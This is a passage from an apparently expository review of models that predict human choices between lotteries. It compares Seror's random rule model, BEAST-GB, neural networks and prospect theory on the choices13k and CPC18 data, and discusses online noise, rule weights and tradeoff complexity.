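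Seror's suggestion that much of the mixture's earlier advantage was specific to choices13k does not convincingly explain an error this large. Seror also scored each model on all 354,400 individual choices with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the choice, coded as 1 or 0. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the mixture's score was worse, at 0.2713. The random rule model's Brier score exceeds its error on menu frequencies by 0.18, and this difference should be about the same for every model. Always predicting 50% would therefore give an error on menu frequencies of about 0.07, and a model that had learned anything general about lotteries should do better.

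An error of 0.094 is close to what the mixture would produce if its predictions were unrelated to the choices and typically lay 15 percentage points from 50%. That could happen if the software matched predictions to the wrong menus or received the lotteries in the wrong format. Swapping left and right throughout is a less likely cause, because it would probably have pushed the error above 0.15.

Other models trained on choices13k transfer much better. Thomas and colleagues tested six, including two versions of Peterson's context-dependent network, and found errors between 0.015 and 0.025 on CPC18. Their test also included problems with hidden probabilities, but it is hard to see why the mixture should fail where a less constrained network succeeds. Until someone reproduces the result from the mixture's individual predictions, it should not count against the mixture or in favour of rules.

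The random rule model's own transfer result is more useful. Its error of 0.0148 on different people and mostly different lotteries is about as low as any that Thomas and colleagues found for models trained on choices13k. In Thomas and colleagues' test, BEAST, which Erev and colleagues had fitted to laboratory data, had lower errors of 0.010 and 0.008 on the two parts of CPC18. That comparison is biased towards BEAST, because CPC18 includes the data used to fit it.

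### Online noise

Thomas and colleagues also investigated why models trained on online data do worse on laboratory data, and vice versa. The two groups of participants differed most when one lottery was clearly better. On 95% of menus with a dominating lottery, the share choosing it was between 84% and 100% in the CPC15 laboratory data and between 62% and 97% in the online choices13k data.

They then took a neural network trained on the laboratory choices and added two sources of noise. A proportion g of people guess, and everyone else's log-odds of choosing a lottery shrink by a factor f:

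predicted frequency = g/2 + (1 − g) × S(f × log-odds in the laboratory),

where S turns log-odds back into a probability. The best estimates were g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. A lottery that 95% of laboratory participants would choose should then attract 76% of online participants. With only these two extra numbers, the network's error on the choices13k training set fell from 0.0269 to 0.0149, which closed more than half of the gap to a network trained on choices13k itself.

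For lotteries that 80% to 99% of laboratory participants would choose, this noise has the same effect as tossing a coin for between a third and half of choices. This is a natural explanation for much of the weight that the random rule model gives to "always left" and "always right".

### Behavioural theories inside machine learning

Behavioural theory was useful in the CPC18 competition, where researchers had to predict choices on 60 new problems. Plonsky and colleagues report that the only entry of the 20 that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth. An entry based heavily on BEAST, with no machine learning, came second and was not significantly worse than the winner.

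They also compared several theories on 48 of the new problems, using only choices made before feedback. They tested each theory on its own and as one input to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Theory | Error on its own | Error as an input |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, with noise | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, without noise | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
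| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

The priority heuristic's error is very large partly because the heuristic has no randomness. If 60% of people take a lottery, a theory that predicts 100% has a squared error of 0.16, even though it is right about the majority. Prospect theory without noise has the same problem, and adding noise cuts its error by a factor of seven. A single heuristic therefore cannot predict frequencies well, but this does not show how well several heuristics would predict them together.

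The winning entry used BEAST's predictions and features based on its components as inputs to boosted trees. Plonsky and colleagues now call this model BEAST-GB and report that it outperforms deep learning on large data sets and generalises across experimental settings. The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), concludes that theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts less well. This matters for BEAST because Peterson and colleagues had found that it fell behind their best networks as the amount of data grew.

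Seror's rules can serve as inputs in the same way, but they help less. Adding their recommendations to the summary statistics lowered the trees' error only from 0.0100 to 0.0096, so a researcher who only wants accurate forecasts has little reason to include them. The small gain doesn't show that people ignore the rules, because the trees can already reproduce much of what the rules would recommend.

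### The estimated weights

The table gives each rule's average share of the weight on active rules, from the version of the random rule model that minimises prediction error and from the two-step estimator. The last column shows how much the error rises when Seror removes a rule and refits the gate.

| Rule | Weight, prediction fit | Weight, two-step | Rise in error if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
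| Always left | 28.0% | 10.9% | 72%, with "always right" |
| Always right | 26.0% | 12.3% | 72%, with "always left" |
| Salience | 9.4% | 22.8% | 4.7% |
| Regret | 7.4% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Modal outcome | 6.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Best outcome | 5.2% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| Worst outcome | 5.1% | 13.1% | 1.0% |
| Second salience | 3.9% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Second disappointment | 3.3% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| Median regret | 3.2% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
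| Disappointment | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Midrange | 0.8% | 0.0% | −0.3% |

The two methods give the attention rules different weights, 54% and 23%. Their weights for salience, the best outcome and the worst outcome also differ by a factor of more than two. Both methods would converge on the same weights if the linear gate were correct, but Seror's test rejected it for nine of the eleven rules. Neither set of weights therefore reliably measures how often people use each rule. The ranking is somewhat more reliable, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two lists. Salience ranks first in both.

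The weights from the prediction fit barely change from one random split to another, but this is only weak evidence that they are stable, because any two training sets share about 90% of their menus. Despite this overlap, when the rules were ranked by the effect of removing each one, the average correlation between splits was only 0.44.

A simpler possible explanation for the regret rule's weight is that people notice when one lottery is better in every respect and choose it without anticipating any regret. The rule's weight averages 7.4% over all menus, but the rule is active on only 30% of them, so it has about a quarter of the weight where it is active. Whenever one lottery dominates the other, the regret rule is active and picks the dominating one. For example, someone who takes a 60% chance of 12 dollars over a 70% chance will miss a prize that the other lottery pays with probability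 0.28 (0.4 × 0.7), while someone who takes the 70% chance will do so with probability 0.18. Thomas and colleagues found that one lottery dominates in 16% of choices13k problems, so dominance accounts for roughly half of the menus on which the regret rule is active.

### Tradeoff complexity

Seror also examined how the weights change as menus become more difficult, using a measure called tradeoff complexity, which draws on work by Enke and Shubatt. For each amount x, let F(x) be the chance that the first lottery pays x or less, and G(x) the same chance for the second. The excess dissimilarity of the menu is

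d = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx − |difference in expected value|,

and tradeoff complexity is log(1 + d).

For L1 and L2, F and G differ by 0.4 for amounts from 0 to 5 dollars, where L1 has the advantage, and by 0.6 from 5 to 12 dollars, where L2 does. The areas are 2.0 and 4.2, for a total of 6.2. Subtracting the difference in expected value, 2.2, leaves d = 4. In general, d is twice the smaller of the two areas, so it measures how much a person must give up whichever lottery they take. It is zero exactly when one lottery dominates or the two are identical. For example, a 70% chance of 12 dollars dominates a 60% chance of 12 dollars, and d is zero because the total area and the difference in expected value are both 1.2.

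Seror divided the menus into ten equal groups by complexity. From the simplest group to the most complex, the weight on the attention rules rises markedly, and the weight on salience also rises. Regret has its highest weight in the simplest groups and falls almost to zero in the most complex. The modal-outcome rule has its highest weight in the middle groups. Seror also found these shifts in the gate's weights before the model drops inactive rules, so they are not just a result of which rules are active.

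The shifts are consistent with people comparing lotteries carefully when it is easy and using cruder methods when it is hard. But the regret rule would decline in much the same way if it were a proxy for dominance, since the menus with a dominating lottery are the ones with zero complexity. The attention rules could rise simply because people make more errors on hard comparisons.

The measure also depends on the stakes. Doubling every amount in L1 and L2 doubles d, although the tradeoff between safety and a larger prize stays the same. Some of the apparent effect of complexity may therefore come from larger amounts.

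A related analysis sorts menus by how much the lotteries' standard deviations differ. Again, as the difference grows, regret's weight falls steeply and the attention rules' weight rises.

### Removing rules

Removing any one of the ten other rules raises the error by at most about 5%, because several rules usually agree and the gate can shift weight to the ones that remain. The second salience rule has only 3.9% of the weight, but removing it raises the error the most, which suggests that no other rule makes the same recommendations. The model predicts slightly better without the midrange rule.

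Seror also used an algorithm to select smaller libraries of rules based on the training data. The three-rule libraries always consisted of the two attention rules and salience, and their error was 0.0199. With five rules, usually including regret and the modal outcome, the error was 0.0139, and with seven it was 0.0127. The full library had an error of 0.0120 in these runs, so most of the accuracy comes from a handful of rules.

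Without the two attention rules, the error rises from 0.0117 to 0.0201. The other ten rules improve on neural expected utility by only about a fifth as much as the full model does, and they predict only slightly better than neural prospect theory. This comparison puts the ten rules at a disadvantage, because removing the attention rules also removes the model's only source of noise. When all the active rules agree, the reduced model must predict a frequency of 0 or 1, whereas the neural utility models still have logit noise.

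Seror's other benchmarks are evidence that the attention rules don't do most of the predicting by themselves, although they could, because the gate can turn them into an ordinary logit regression on features such as expected value. A logit regression on the summary statistics has an error of 0.0236, worse than the ten rules alone. Adding the rules' recommendations as predictors lowers the error to 0.0158, and the random rule model reaches 0.0117 with much the same information. So the recommendations improve the predictions, and they help more when their influence can vary from menu to menu. The drop in accuracy when Seror scrambled the recommendations supports this.

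This conclusion needs qualifying, because the boosted trees achieve 0.0100 from the summary statistics without any rules. The logit regression's failure therefore shows that its linear form is inadequate, and rules are one of several ways to improve on it. Seror argues correctly that the trees don't explain behaviour. But if the rules described the process correctly, a model given them in advance should predict better than one that had to learn everything from the data.

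### Switching or different people?

All these weights describe the group as a whole, so a salience weight of 9.4% could arise because everyone switches between rules and sometimes uses salience, or because a minority always uses it. The shifts with complexity are ambiguous in the same way, because the gate describes how the mixture changes from menu to menu but doesn't show whether any individual changed rules.

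For the attention rules, the 54% must come from people who chose both sides, whether through inattention, guessing or ordinary mistakes. It cannot come from a mix of people who always pressed "left" and people who always pressed "right", because the experimenters had already removed anyone who took the same side more than 80% of the time.

Differences between models also look smaller in predictions for individuals. Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture of theories to each participant and predicted that person's other choices with an average error of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory. The mixture's error was therefore 8% lower, whereas on the pooled frequencies it was 45% lower than that of neural prospect theory. Some narrowing was inevitable, because one person's frequencies contain far more sampling error, which no model can predict. Part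 of the rest may be due to differences between people, which can look like an effect of the menu when a model is fitted to pooled data.

CPC18 would allow a more direct test because it records each person's repeated choices. Seror's transfer exercise used those records but predicted a single probability for everyone who faced a given menu. A researcher could instead estimate each person's rule weights from some problems, predict that person's choice frequencies in the others, and do the same with a utility model fitted to each person.
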